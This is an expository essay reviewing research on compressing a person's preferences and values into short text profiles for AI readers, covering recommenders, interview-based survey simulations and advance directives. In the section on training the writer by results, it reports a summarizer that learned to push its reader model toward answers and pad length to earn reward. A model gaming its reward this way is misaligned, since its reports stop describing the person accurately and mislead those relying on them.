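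Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, made this kind of testing part of writing the profile. Some developers train chatbots to follow a written list of principles, which they call a constitution. Findeis and colleagues work backwards, from people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies to a list of principles that would reproduce those choices. In symbols, they look for the list $c$ of at most $n$ principles that maximizes

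$$\text{agreement}\big(\text{original choices},\ \text{choices a model makes using } c\big).$$

Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model looks at each pair of replies and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program sorts the suggestions into clusters with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one suggestion from each cluster.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and says which reply the principle favours or that it isn't relevant.
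5. The program ranks the principles by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the best few. It drops any that apply to less than a tenth of the pairs.

Steps 4 and 5 mattered most. When Findeis and colleagues left them out, agreement fell on every dataset they tried. A language model can easily suggest a plausible reason for a single choice, but most such reasons don't hold for the person's other choices.

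In one experiment, researchers wrote a list of principles from 65 human choices between two replies and tested it on 65 other choices. The principles didn't help GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predict ordinary choices, because it already guessed well without them. The researchers then reversed every choice, so that the reply people had rejected counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices without principles, but with 66% when it had a list. A few sentences were enough to override many of its assumptions about what people like, at least when the preferences were consistently unusual.

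There is much less evidence about individuals. Findeis and colleagues picked two users of a chatbot comparison website who had different preferences, with 9 and 12 recorded choices, and wrote three principles for each. Each list improved predictions of its own user's choices and worked less well for the other user. But there were too few choices to set any aside for testing, so the principles were tested only on the choices they came from. With nine choices, a principle that predicts no better than chance has about a 2% probability of getting at least eight right, so a program that tries a hundred such principles will find, on average, about two that do this well.

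Findeis and colleagues warn that several quite different lists of principles may fit the same choices equally well, and that a good fit doesn't show that anyone used the principles. One principle they tested favours whichever reply "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It matched 57% of the choices it applied to on the comparison website. Presumably nobody there values padding, but people may choose longer replies because they look more thorough or contain more. If a profile writer finds such a habit in Joan's choices, only Joan can say whether it reflects anything she cares about.

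### Training the writer by results

Recommender systems have far more data to work with. In early 2024, Dai and colleagues tested their pair of language models on 300 people who had each rated 150 films. The models predicted how many stars a person would give a film, which of two films the person rated higher, and which of two the person had watched. They did about as well on the two comparisons when they read a profile as when they read the ratings directly. They predicted stars better from the ratings when the history was long. A conventional recommender improved a lot when it could learn from other people's ratings, which the language models couldn't use without special training for the task.

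Gao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles*, addressed this by training both models. Their system, LangPTune, starts from four products that a customer bought and reviewed, and holds back the fifth. The writer produces two different profiles of the customer. For each one, the recommender ranks every product in the catalogue, and the profile that puts the fifth product higher wins. Training then makes the writer more likely to produce text like the winner. In the ideal case, one round changes the probability of writing profile $p$ from history $h$ as follows:

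$$\pi_{\text{new}}(p\mid h)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{old}}(p\mid h)\,e^{\eta\,U(p)}$$

Here $U(p)$ is the profile's ranking score and $\eta$ sets how strongly the writer responds to it. With $\eta = 2$, if two profiles were equally likely and their scores differ by 0.5, the higher-scoring one becomes $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, times as likely as the other. A penalty for straying too far from the original model keeps the text readable. Gao and colleagues alternate between training the writer this way and training the recommender to use the profiles.

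On a catalogue of 10,533 films and television programmes, the untrained system put the customer's next purchase in its top twenty 5.4% of the time. Training only the recommender raised this to 9.4%, and full training raised it to 9.7%. On books, with a smaller writer, the untrained system scored 34.0%. Training only the recommender raised this to 35.9%, while training only the writer raised it to 42.1%. Whether to improve the writer or the recommender first seems to depend on the case.

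Training could have produced profiles that others couldn't understand, so Gao and colleagues had people and GPT-4 use the profiles to guess which of two films a customer watched next. People were right 58.9% of the time with trained profiles and 54.7% with untrained ones, while GPT-4 was right 76.7% and 73.3% of the time. The difference for people could be due to chance, but training at least didn't make the profiles harder to understand. People got strikingly little out of either kind of profile, since guessing would give 50%.

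Rewarding a writer for good predictions has a risk, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) encountered at LinkedIn in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model to summarize members' careers, job applications and searches. A larger model read each summary and predicted whether the member would apply for a particular job, and they rewarded the small model when the prediction was right.

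In one version, the reward also grew with the reader's confidence. The summaries then began to push the reader toward an answer instead of describing the member, with one stating that the "relevance score for these job types is extremely high". Summaries also kept getting longer until the researchers penalized any over 150 tokens (words or pieces of words). Basing the reward only on whether the reader's answer was right worked better. Twenty LinkedIn employees who read summaries of themselves rated them about 4 out of 5 on average for both content and accuracy.

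A writer trained this way on choices like Joan's would learn to write whatever moves the reader toward the right answer, which will usually be a true statement about her. But if the reader tends to underestimate how much treatment older women want, exaggerating Joan's wish for treatment would earn more reward than describing it accurately.

### How much length matters

Gao and colleagues trained versions of LangPTune with different limits on profile length, and one version with no profile, in which the recommender worked directly from the descriptions and reviews of the four earlier purchases. The last column below shows the share of the record retained. It uses a baseline of 1.3%, which is how often the next purchase appears in a list of the twenty most popular items.

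| Longest profile allowed | Roughly, in words | Next purchase in top twenty | Share of the record retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 50 | 6.0% | 54% |
| 128 tokens | 100 | 9.0% | 87% |
| 256 tokens | 190 | 9.3% | 91% |
| 512 tokens | 380 | 9.7% | 95% |
| No profile, full record | | 10.1% | 100% |

Lengthening the profile from 50 words to 100 made a large difference, but extending it to nearly 400 made little further difference. Using a profile in place of the raw text made the results only slightly worse, but these records were short to begin with. In the guessing test, the raw text about a customer averaged 465 words and the trained profile 256, so the writer cut the text by less than half. A two-hour interview with Joan would need far more compression.

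Dai and colleagues found no consistent benefit from increasing profiles from 50 words to 200, although longer ones helped a little with the comparisons between films. Their reader had no training, so it may not have been able to use the extra detail. Its task was also easier, because a few words about genre help a lot when there are only two films to choose from.

Research on book recommendations also supports keeping profiles to about a hundred words. *Recommendations by Concise User Profiles from Review Text* (Torbati, Tigunova and colleagues, 2023) limited profiles to 128 tokens and found that raising the limit to 256 or 512 improved recommendations only slightly and made training much longer.

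Arora and colleagues cut finished summaries short and found that the first two lines provided only about 15% of the whole summary's improvement over LinkedIn's existing text features, while the first three lines provided about 60%. The opening sentence of their sample summary gives the member's current job, which the existing features probably covered already. Having the writer start again with a lower length limit, and leave out what the reader already knows, would therefore be a better way to shorten a profile than cutting it off after two lines.

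A hundred words seems to be enough to capture what someone buys in one department of a shop, but it may not be enough to capture Joan's values. If her views on money, medical care, honesty and each member of her family took a hundred words apiece, they would soon fill more than a page.

### When a summary beats its source

Torbati and colleagues studied people who write long book reviews. One recommender they tested turned each review into a row of numbers and averaged the rows. They scored its rankings from 0 to 100, based on how high the right book appeared in the top five. They then gave it only the sentences with the most uncommon words from the same reviews, up to 128 tokens in total. Its score rose from 9.4 to 24.4 on Amazon reviews and from 23.8 to 30.3 on Goodreads reviews.

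The program had copied these sentences from the reviews, so they contained nothing new about these people, but they were easier to use. Most of a review is about other things, such as how much the person enjoyed the book or how old they were when they first read it. Suppose ten of Joan's hundred sentences show what she likes to read. When a recommender averages all hundred, those ten make up a tenth of the result, but they make up all of it if the other ninety are removed first. This step would not help a system that could already identify the relevant sentences.

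Arora and colleagues found a similar result at LinkedIn. They measured how often the company's prediction model scored a job that interested a member above one that didn't, where 50% is chance. The existing features gave 74.3%, as did summaries from an untrained writer. The text of the members' records gave 74.7%, and summaries from the trained writer gave 76.9%. But the researchers list the record as 750 tokens long, although members' records averaged about 5,000. The model may therefore have seen only part of each record, while the writer had read all of it. Choosing what to fit into a small space is useful, but this result doesn't show that a summary works better than the whole record.

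A writer trained on many people's records also learns which details tend to predict applications, so it can put those first. It may also add details. When a member had listed only a current job and education, the writer filled in likely skills and the kinds of job the person probably wanted. Such guesses can improve predictions on average because they are true of most people with that background. But they aren't information about the member, and they will be wrong about a head teacher who wants to open a bakery. Given little more than Joan's age and former job, a writer might well add that she is careful with money.

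If a summary has an advantage because the model reading it is weak, that advantage should shrink with a stronger model. Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, tested two models as readers of the same kinds of profile. Their system, BLUE, trains a profile writer on shoppers' clothing purchases, then uses it to write profiles from other kinds of purchases or visits. One reader was a small embedding model, which turns a text into a row of numbers and recommends the items whose numbers are most similar. Its task was to rank the person's actual next item in the top ten out of a hundred. The other reader was a language model about twenty times larger, which picked the next item from a list and predicted the person's ratings.

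| Kind of record | Embedding model, full history | Embedding model, profile | Language model, full history | Language model, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 17.5% | 26.6% | 43.8% | 43.2% |
| Books | 25.6% | 46.6% | 59.2% | 58.2% |
| Electronics | 20.9% | 25.0% | 51.5% | 42.5% |
| Sports | 25.4% | 36.8% | 55.6% | 45.2% |
| Google reviews of places | 24.2% | 36.7% | 22.1% | 35.1% |

The embedding model always did better with the profile. The language model did about equally well with the profile and the full history on clothing and books, and much better with the full history on electronics and sports. The profile helped it only on Google reviews. Those histories were the longest, averaging about 75 visits, and the model did better with just the last ten visits than with all of them, so it seems to have had trouble using so much detail. Newer and larger models handle long texts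 better, so with them a profile would probably beat the full history in fewer cases.

The profile was less useful for predicting ratings. With the full history, the language model's guesses were off by about one star on average, and with the profile they were off by 1.5 to 1.8 stars in all five cases. The profile evidently left out something that the ratings contained, which may have been how generous the person is, since someone who gives nearly everything five stars can have the same tastes as someone who rarely goes above three. Dai and colleagues similarly suspected that a short profile has room for the kinds of film a person chooses but not for what makes one of them better than another. In both studies, the text was better at conveying what people like than how much they like it, just as "She values honesty" leaves out how much Joan values it.

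The language model predicted the next item best when it had both BLUE's profile and the ten most recent items. Someone acting for Joan could likewise keep a few of her recent decisions, in full, with the page about her values.

### What taste in films can reveal

These recommenders measure taste, which may have little to do with values. Gao and colleagues give a sample profile of someone who had watched *Life of Pi*, *10 Cloverfield Lane*, *Inception* and *Kingsman*, describing them as a person who enjoys complex stories, suspense and stunning visuals. That description could fit someone honest or dishonest.

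Books may reveal somewhat more about a person's values. Torbati and colleagues show several profiles of one reviewer. Most are lists of topics, including Norwegian immigration and the Texas cavalry. Another, written by a language model in the first person, describes a history buff who enjoys reading about women, immigrants and marginalized groups. This seems to reflect a value, perhaps concern for people whom others overlook, but the interest could also come from family history, such as having Norwegian grandparents.

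In BLUE, a profile-writing model trained on clothing purchases also did well with books, where it wrote the profiles from people's book purchases. The model's skill at writing useful profiles carried over, but the experiment doesn't show that people's clothes predict what they read.

A direct test would have a reader use profiles written from people's film ratings to predict the same people's answers to Schwartz's values questionnaire. The reader should predict once with the profile and once without it, knowing each person's age and sex both times, because these are related to taste in films and possibly to values. None of these recommender studies ran this test. A weak connection between film taste and values would not be surprising, but it might not help the reader much. If learning that Joan loves war films raised the reader's estimate of the chance that she values tradition from 50% to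 60%, and the new estimate were accurate, the reader would gain only 0.03 bits of information on average.

Film choices are poor evidence of values mainly because people give up almost nothing by watching one film instead of another. Joan's choice therefore rarely shows which of two things matters more to her, though there are exceptions, such as refusing to watch anything in which an animal gets hurt. The ratings in Sorensen and colleagues' study are better evidence, since people disagree about hate speech partly because they weigh free expression and harm differently. But the study only tested whether the profiles could predict more ratings of the same kind.

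If a program wrote about Joan's wishes for her own medical care, the best evidence in her past would be a choice with similar stakes, such as whether she went ahead with a risky operation. One such decision, with her reasons, would probably help a doctor more than a thousand film ratings. If her records contain no such decision, the program should write that it found no evidence of her wishes, so that hospital staff know to ask her family.

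## Predicting a person from a self-description, an interview or its summary

Film ratings reveal little about what Joan would do for her brother. A long interview about her life should reveal more, but a paragraph she writes about herself would take far less of her time. Researchers have given both kinds of text to language models and compared the predictions.

Early simulations of this kind mostly gave the model a few background facts. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) analysed existing collections of judgments, such as whether a comment is offensive. The raters' demographic, social and behavioural traits explained less than 10% of the variation in these judgments. Telling a language model about those traits improved its predictions only modestly, so a useful description needs to contain something more personal.

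### Two hours of questions

Park and colleagues collected several kinds of description from the same 1,052 American adults in the summer of 2024. Each person talked for about two hours with an automated voice interviewer, which worked through 99 scripted questions and added about 82 follow-up questions. Other researchers had written the script for the American Voices Project, a national interview study. The script opens with ten minutes on the person's life story, then covers family, neighbourhood, work, politics, race, health, religion and money. The last question is what the person values most, and the script allows 80 seconds for it. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

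They then answered questions from the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire, played five games for money and wrote a paragraph about themselves. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, questionnaire and games, and the consistency of their responses gives the retest ceiling.

The first version of the study, from 2024, used GPT-4o to make the predictions. For the November 2026 version, Park and colleagues repeated the predictions with Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, and the new figures replace the old ones. The table covers 150 survey questions. The demographics are age, sex, race, party and political ideology. Both shares use the demographic score as the baseline.

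| What the model read | Correct answers | Share of the interview's lead | Reachable gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | −8% | −4% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% | 74% | 35% |
| Bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% | 91% | 43% |
| Whole interview | 69.4% | 100% | 47% |
| Answers to the other survey questions | 69.3% | | 46% |
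| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | | 65% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | | 100% |

Always giving the sample's most common answer would score 59.3%, so the paragraph was worth almost nothing and the demographics only a little more.

The summary kept 91% of the interview's lead over demographics, but the interview itself closed only 47% of the reachable gap, so the summary closed only 43%. A summary that lost nothing would have scored less than one percentage point higher. The remaining ten points between the interview and the retest involve things the interviewer never asked about, or things the model failed to work out from the answers.

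Some of the gap came from the model's limited ability to use the information it was given. Park and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same survey questions. Given the interview and survey answers of someone new, it scored 69.0% before this training and 75.2% after it. Training with demographics alone reached only 62.2%, so the model had not only learned which answers are popular but also become better at using what people had said about themselves. This training requires hundreds of other people's answers to the same question, so nobody could use it for an unusual decision about Joan.

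Switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised the score with interviews from 65.6% to 69.4% and the score with demographics from 56.2% to 60.4%, so the interview's lead stayed at about nine points. With demographics, GPT-4o had scored lower than someone who always gave the most common answer, so much of the improvement may come from the newer model predicting more accurately what most people say.

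The newer model did estimate its own uncertainty fairly accurately. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues had it give a probability for every possible answer. These probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers it rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time. They also scored how much the probabilities improved on using each answer's frequency in the sample, from 0 for no improvement to 1 for perfect prediction. The model scored 0.03 when given demographics, 0.21 with the interview, and 0.28 with the interview and the survey answers. If a model acting for Joan were equally well calibrated on medical questions, it could report a low probability and leave the decision to her sister.

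### What people write for a stranger

The self-description paragraph did poorly partly because of the instructions participants received. Park and colleagues told them to describe themselves as they might to a stranger, including their background, personality and demographics. One 20-year-old from New York mentions a middle-class family, sports, travel, new restaurants, kind friends and a love of the outdoors. A reader would struggle to guess the writer's views on taxes or the death penalty from this description.

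That example has nearly 90 words, but most of the paragraphs were probably much shorter. A typical prompt with a paragraph had 679 tokens, including the survey questions, and one with demographics had 686. The sample demographic description has 28 words, so if the rest of the prompt was the same, the typical paragraph had about 30. A prompt with the interview had more than 21,000 tokens.

The paragraph also replaced the demographics instead of adding to them. The demographic description always gave the person's party and ideology, which many people would leave out when introducing themselves. That could explain why the model got only 59% right on political attitudes with the paragraph, compared with 62% with demographics, even though it did better with the paragraph on facts and behaviour (68% compared with 65%). Park and colleagues didn't test the two together, so a paragraph might still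 have helped a reader who already knew the person's age, sex and politics.

The personality results give a better idea of what people leave out. The model estimated five traits on a scale from 1 to 5, and the table shows its average error on three of them.

| Trait | Demographics | Paragraph | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to new experiences | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Extraversion | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
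| Neuroticism, or proneness to worry and distress | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

A short self-description predicted openness and extraversion almost as well as a two-hour interview did, but it predicted neuroticism no better than demographics. People readily tell strangers that they love travel and have many friends, but they may not mention that they lie awake worrying. The interviewer asked directly about stress, depression and hard times. If Joan writes her profile as an introduction, she may also leave out her fears about illness, which her doctors would need to know.

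### Length or content

The summary beat the paragraph by nine points, but the two differ in more than length. GPT-4o wrote the summaries by converting each interview into a list of labelled facts, such as "siblings: only child" and "marital history: married twice". The summaries therefore drew on answers to carefully chosen questions, while people wrote the paragraphs themselves and included whatever came to mind.

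It's unclear how long the summaries were. If one had eight words for each scripted question, it would run to about 800 words, which is closer to two pages than one. The summaries' success shows that a reader doesn't need the participants' own phrasing, hesitations and anecdotes, but the same facts might not fit into the three sentences of Joan's profile.

Shortening the interview gives better evidence about the effect of length. Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of the exchanges and kept the rest in order. With about 1,300 of the participant's words left, the model still kept 74% of the interview's lead. But the remaining 36 or so exchanges come from across the script, so they still touch on family, health, politics and money. Covering many subjects briefly may matter more than length. Researchers could test this by cutting the summary to thirty words, or by having people write thirty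 words on each of ten set subjects.

The relevance of the text to the question also matters. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) used published interviews with 1,000 public figures. For 100 of them, the researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, answer questions from recent interviews as that person would, and three other models rated from 1 to 5 how closely each answer matched the real one. Adding a biographical profile from Wikipedia to the person's name changed the average rating by no more than 0.04. Adding the 100 earlier exchanges most similar to the question raised it by 0.25 to 0.40, depending on which model rated the answers.

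The biography probably failed because GPT-4.1 already had information about these people. It has none about Joan, so her life story would help more. The comparison between kinds of interview material should apply to her better than the biography result does. One of the rating models scored answers based on ten relevant exchanges as closer, on average, than answers based on a hundred random ones (3.46 against 3.38). An exchange averaged about 100 words, so the ten came to roughly two pages. However, the answering model contradicted known facts about the person less often with 1,000 exchanges in chronological order than with 100 relevant ones.

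A written profile stays the same whatever question is asked. With access to Joan's full interview, a program could find, for example, the few minutes in which she talked about her husband's last illness and show them to the doctor. If only the profile is kept, its writer has to guess in advance which parts of the interview the doctor will need.

### Facts come through better than moral views

The overall scores mix questions about whether someone has a supervisor at work with questions about right and wrong. Park and colleagues report accuracy by type of question, so we can calculate how much of the reachable gap the interview closed for each type.

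| Type of question | Demographics | Interview | Retest | Gap closed by the interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 65% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and happiness | 45% | 66% | 76% | 68% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 62% | 67% | 78% | 31% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 61% | 65% | 79% | 22% |

The last row is closest to the purpose of a value profile, and the interview did worst there. The shares are approximate because the percentages are rounded, but rounding can't explain the difference between 75% and 22%.

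The transcripts themselves contained less about moral questions. A language model that read 200 of them found that interviewees had stated or implied the answer to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes. They stated a moral attitude outright just 1% of the time. Someone who says "I've been on disability for about 17 years" has also revealed that they have no supervisor. It is harder to infer from a person's childhood and work history whether they think sex before marriage is wrong.

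When an interview transcript neither stated nor clearly implied an answer, the model was still five points more accurate with the transcript than with demographics. It must have picked up weaker clues, though Park and colleagues don't know which.

People's other survey answers predicted their moral attitudes better than the interview did. With those answers the model got 68% right, which closes 39% of the gap, and adding the interview raised accuracy only to 69%. But much of the survey's predictive power came from closely related questions. For example, when the model predicted someone's view of sex before marriage between adults, it had that person's answer to the same question about teenagers.

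Park and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on 100 participants. When they removed only the question they wanted to predict, predictions from the survey answers were 64.3% accurate, about the same as predictions from the interview. When they removed the whole block of related questions, accuracy fell to 60.2%, almost four points below the interview. Specific answers helped much more with closely related questions than with distant ones. The interview was less precise, but it depended less on having asked something similar.

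### Choices that cost money

The descriptions didn't help predict participants' choices in the games. In one, participants divided $5 between themselves and a stranger. In another, they decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, who received three times the amount sent and could return some of it. The other games also set a person's own earnings against generosity, trust or cooperation. Participants knew that one of the games would determine a real bonus.

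Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.27 |
| Self-written paragraph | 0.27 |
| Interview | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The average choice in each game, for everyone | 0.28 |
| The same people's choices two weeks later | 0.21 |

An error of 0.28 equals $1.40 out of $5. Predictions based on two hours of conversation were no more accurate than assuming that everyone makes the average choice.

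The interviews did contain a little information about who was more generous. Within each game, the correlation between predicted and real choices averaged 0.11 with the interview and 0.04 with demographics, compared with 0.44 between people's first choices and their choices when they played again. But the model also misjudged how people in general would behave, and that error far outweighed the small gain. Participants sent 68% of their money in the trust game, while the model predicted 51% from their interviews and 50% with no information about them. Selfishness alone wouldn't explain such low predictions, because strangers returned 47% of the tripled money on average, or about $1.41 for each dollar sent, so participants would have earned more by sending more.

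Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. That would be a problem for profiles, since the games were the only choices in the study that cost participants anything. But the interview transcripts rarely covered anything similar to the games. A check using a model identified a basis for inferring a choice in only 5.5% of cases. How someone treats an anonymous stranger over a few dollars is also weak evidence of what they would give up for a brother. To learn what Joan would sacrifice for her brother, an interviewer should ask what she has already done for him.

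### How a model fills the gaps

If a model reads "Joan dislikes waste" and has to predict her view of gun permits, its answer will come mostly from what it assumes about people in general or people like Joan. To measure this, Park and colleagues compared predictions from each description with predictions from demographics alone.

Predictions made from the self-written paragraph matched the demographic predictions 75% of the time and the person's real answers only 60% of the time. When the two predictions differed, the one made from the paragraph was right 39% of the time and the demographic one 42%, so the personal details changed some predictions without improving them. Predictions made from the interview and survey answers together matched the person's real answers 73% of the time and the demographic predictions 69% of the time.

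Park and colleagues describe the paragraph's result as stereotyping, but the model may instead have been giving the answers it would give for anyone. For 200 participants, they also had it answer with no information about the person. The predictions from paragraphs agreed with these blank predictions 79% of the time, more often than with the predictions from demographics. A typical paragraph apparently changed the model's predictions little, and Joan's three-sentence profile could easily have as little effect.

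This also makes people look more alike than they are. The table compares the spread of the predicted answers with the spread of the real ones, and a value of 1 would mean that both vary equally.

| What the model read | Spread of answers | Average strength of the link between two attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written paragraph | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Demographics | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Interview | 0.84 | 0.24 |
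| Interview and survey answers | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Real answers | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Some flattening is reasonable. A careful guesser who isn't sure whether Joan is unusual will usually guess that she isn't, so the guesses vary less than the people do. A conventional statistical program trained on the survey answers had a spread of 0.85, about the same as the model with an interview and far above the 0.56 of the model with the paragraph. The amount of flattening also depends on the model. GPT-4o showed very little with demographics, although it was less accurate.

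The last column shows how strongly people's answers to different questions correlate. Real attitudes are only loosely connected, with an average absolute correlation of 0.12, but in the predictions from demographics it was three times as high. Politics accounted for much of the difference. The average correlation between people's attitudes and their ideology was 0.26 in real life and 0.57 in those predictions. For example, one Republican participant strongly supported his party on immigration and drugs but also wanted legal marijuana and abortion rights. A model given only his party and ideology would probably have mispredicted his views on marijuana and abortion.

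Park and colleagues attribute the paragraph's low figure in that column to noise, although it looks like a good result. Predictions with random errors are only weakly related to each other and to the truth.

Both faults matter for profiles, which are mainly meant to show where someone differs from other people. If Joan's profile mentioned that she votes Republican, a model might predict that she holds the standard Republican view on assisted dying more confidently than that one fact justifies. Stating her actual view would prevent this. If the writer doesn't know her view, leaving out her party might do less harm than including it.

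When the model used the paragraph, its accuracy differed by 10.3 points between the political groups it predicted best and worst. When it used the interview and survey answers, the difference was 5.2 points, the same as the difference in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers.

### Why the digital twins did worse

Peng and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about rich records in a 2026 *Science Advances* study. Their simulated people, which they call digital twins, correlated with the real ones at only about 0.20, and predictions from a full record were no more accurate than predictions from demographics. The records came from Twin-2K-500, a public collection in which more than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions. Answering took about two and a half hours on average, longer than the interviews that Park and colleagues held.

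Part of the difference is that Park and colleagues calculated their best-known correlations within each person. For the personality traits in their study, the interview gives a correlation of 0.83 within a person but only 0.56 across people.

0.56 is still well above 0.20. With the interview, the correlation across people was 0.57 on survey questions with ordered answers, although the method Park and colleagues used there corrects for coarse answer scales and tends to give higher figures. In their money games, the correlation was 0.11, which is lower than Peng and colleagues' average. The same model, given the same interviews, therefore predicted survey answers much better than behavior in the games.

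Peng and colleagues set harder tasks than Park and colleagues, who mostly predicted answers to a famous survey on politics, religion, family and work, all topics their interview had covered. Peng and colleagues brought back 1,784 people from their collection for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including whether they would share a misleading article, apply for a particular job or trust an algorithm to hire staff. Some studies used newly invented situations, so neither the person's record nor the model's training data was likely to contain a close match.

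The records also differed in content. More than half of the 500 questions in Twin-2K-500 came from personality tests, and another 85 tested cognitive abilities. Others covered economic preferences, errors of reasoning and what people would pay for various products. Such answers may show that Joan is conscientious, patient and good at arithmetic, but they have little to do with her opinion of hiring algorithms. They resemble the survey answers that remained in Park and colleagues' test after every related question was removed.

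The full records did help Peng and colleagues' model to rank people. The correlation was 0.08 with no information about the person, 0.145 with demographics and 0.197 with the full records. Squaring these figures shows that the predictions account for under 1%, about 2% and about 4% of the variation between people. The improvement is real, but it would be of very little use to someone making a decision on Joan's behalf.

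The age of the model probably doesn't explain the difference. In Park and colleagues' study, a much newer model improved the predictions from demographics as much as those from interviews, so a newer model might well have raised all of Peng and colleagues' scores without making the full record more useful. Peng and colleagues also object that outsiders can't inspect the interviews, which remain private because people could be identified from them. Several members of Park's team have since founded or taken shares in companies that simulate people, which is another reason to want independent tests.

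Predicting Joan's decision about a ventilator could resemble either study, depending on what her record covers. If it covers her childhood, politics and spending, the reader has much the same information as Peng and colleagues' model, and a record that took hours of her time may predict her decision little better than her age and sex do. If it includes her answers about two or three similar cases, such as a feeding tube after a stroke, the reader has the kind of closely related answers that worked best for Park and colleagues.

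## Advance directives: written values read by families and doctors

Doctors and relatives were reading descriptions like Joan's long before language models were. People write advance directives while they can still make decisions, to tell whoever will later decide for them what they want. That decision may come ten years after the directive was written, in an illness nobody foresaw. Many of the readers have known the patient for decades, which gives them an advantage over a language model.

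A scenario-based directive describes particular illnesses and records which treatments the person would want in each. Joan's might describe a severe stroke with a poor chance of recovery and record whether she would want a ventilator, a feeding tube or resuscitation. A value-based directive records what matters to her in general, such as whether she cares more about living longer or living comfortably, and the reader has to work out whether she would want a ventilator. Her values apply to every illness, but two readers can draw opposite conclusions from them, while the scenarios give exact answers for only a few illnesses.

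Many forms ask about both values and preferences. *Promoting Advance Care Planning for Persons with Dementia* describes the LEAD Guide, a form for people in the early stages of dementia. Its values section asks how much they worry about being a burden to their family, how they weigh quality of life against length of life, and who should take part in decisions. A separate section asks for their preferences. The designers expect the values to change little, so that a relative can use them as a guide.

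Some forms also leave room for the patient's own words. According to *Content analysis of Advance Directives completed by patients with advanced cancer*, 41% of patients in one trial filled in a free-text section for other preferences, mostly to explain earlier answers. Free text can also record conditional wishes that don't fit a tick box. One British patient wanted a representative to choose between a nursing home, a hospital and a hospice if treatment at home proved impossible or distressed the family.

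### What relatives know without a form

To test surrogates, researchers ask patients what they would want in imagined illnesses and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. In one scenario that Shalowitz and colleagues quote, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine for months, and the question is whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stops. The team's earlier review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), covered 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't make surrogates more accurate.

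Results vary a good deal between studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reports a median accuracy of 71% for scenarios involving dementia or similar conditions, with about half the studies between 64% and 75%. One study reached 99%, but only for treatment in the patient's current state of health, where nearly everyone wants to be treated.

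The 68% should be compared with the accuracy of assuming that each patient wants what most patients want. In *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) asked 401 outpatients aged 65 or over about four treatments in nine scenarios, and asked their chosen surrogates to predict the answers. This assumption predicted patients' choices as well as the surrogates did. In a two-year follow-up by some of the same researchers, rules based on other patients' choices did better than the surrogates.

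Shalowitz and colleagues built a cruder rule from published surveys. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it otherwise. Where a scenario gave no odds, they used whether it described the outlook positively or negatively. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time in the same scenarios. These scenarios were probably easier than average.

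On this evidence, surrogates who have known the patient for decades score no better on average than the rule, although the two may make mistakes about different patients. Suppose 80 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment. The rule is right about all 80 and wrong about the other 20. Surrogates could also score 80% by being wrong about 10 of the 80 and right about 10 of the 20. Patients with unusual wishes would then be far better off with surrogates.

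Joan's wish is fairly ordinary. She would accept a ventilator for a one-in-twenty chance of recognizing her granddaughter, and she would also get one under the rule. A doctor who knew only the rule would have treated her correctly, but one who relied on "She dislikes waste" might not have.

### Giving the form to people who know the patient

Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, ran the most direct test of whether a written directive helps surrogates predict a patient's wishes. They randomly assigned 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and their chosen surrogates, mostly spouses and children, to five groups. In one group, surrogates made their predictions without a directive. In the other four, they first read a scenario-based or value-based directive the patient had completed, and either did or didn't discuss it with the patient. All surrogates predicted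 the patient's wishes about the same four treatments in nine scenarios.

Neither form made surrogates significantly more accurate, with or without the discussion, in any scenario or for any treatment. But the trial could easily have missed a gain of three percentage points, though probably not a gain of ten. In a later study using the same kind of questionnaire, surrogates' individual scores had a standard deviation of about 16 points. With some 80 pairs in each group, that gives a margin of error of about 5 points when comparing two groups.

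One explanation is that the forms contained only what relatives already knew. Another is that relatives read something new but still based their predictions on their own impressions, or on what they would want themselves. These problems need different fixes, and the trial can't distinguish between them.

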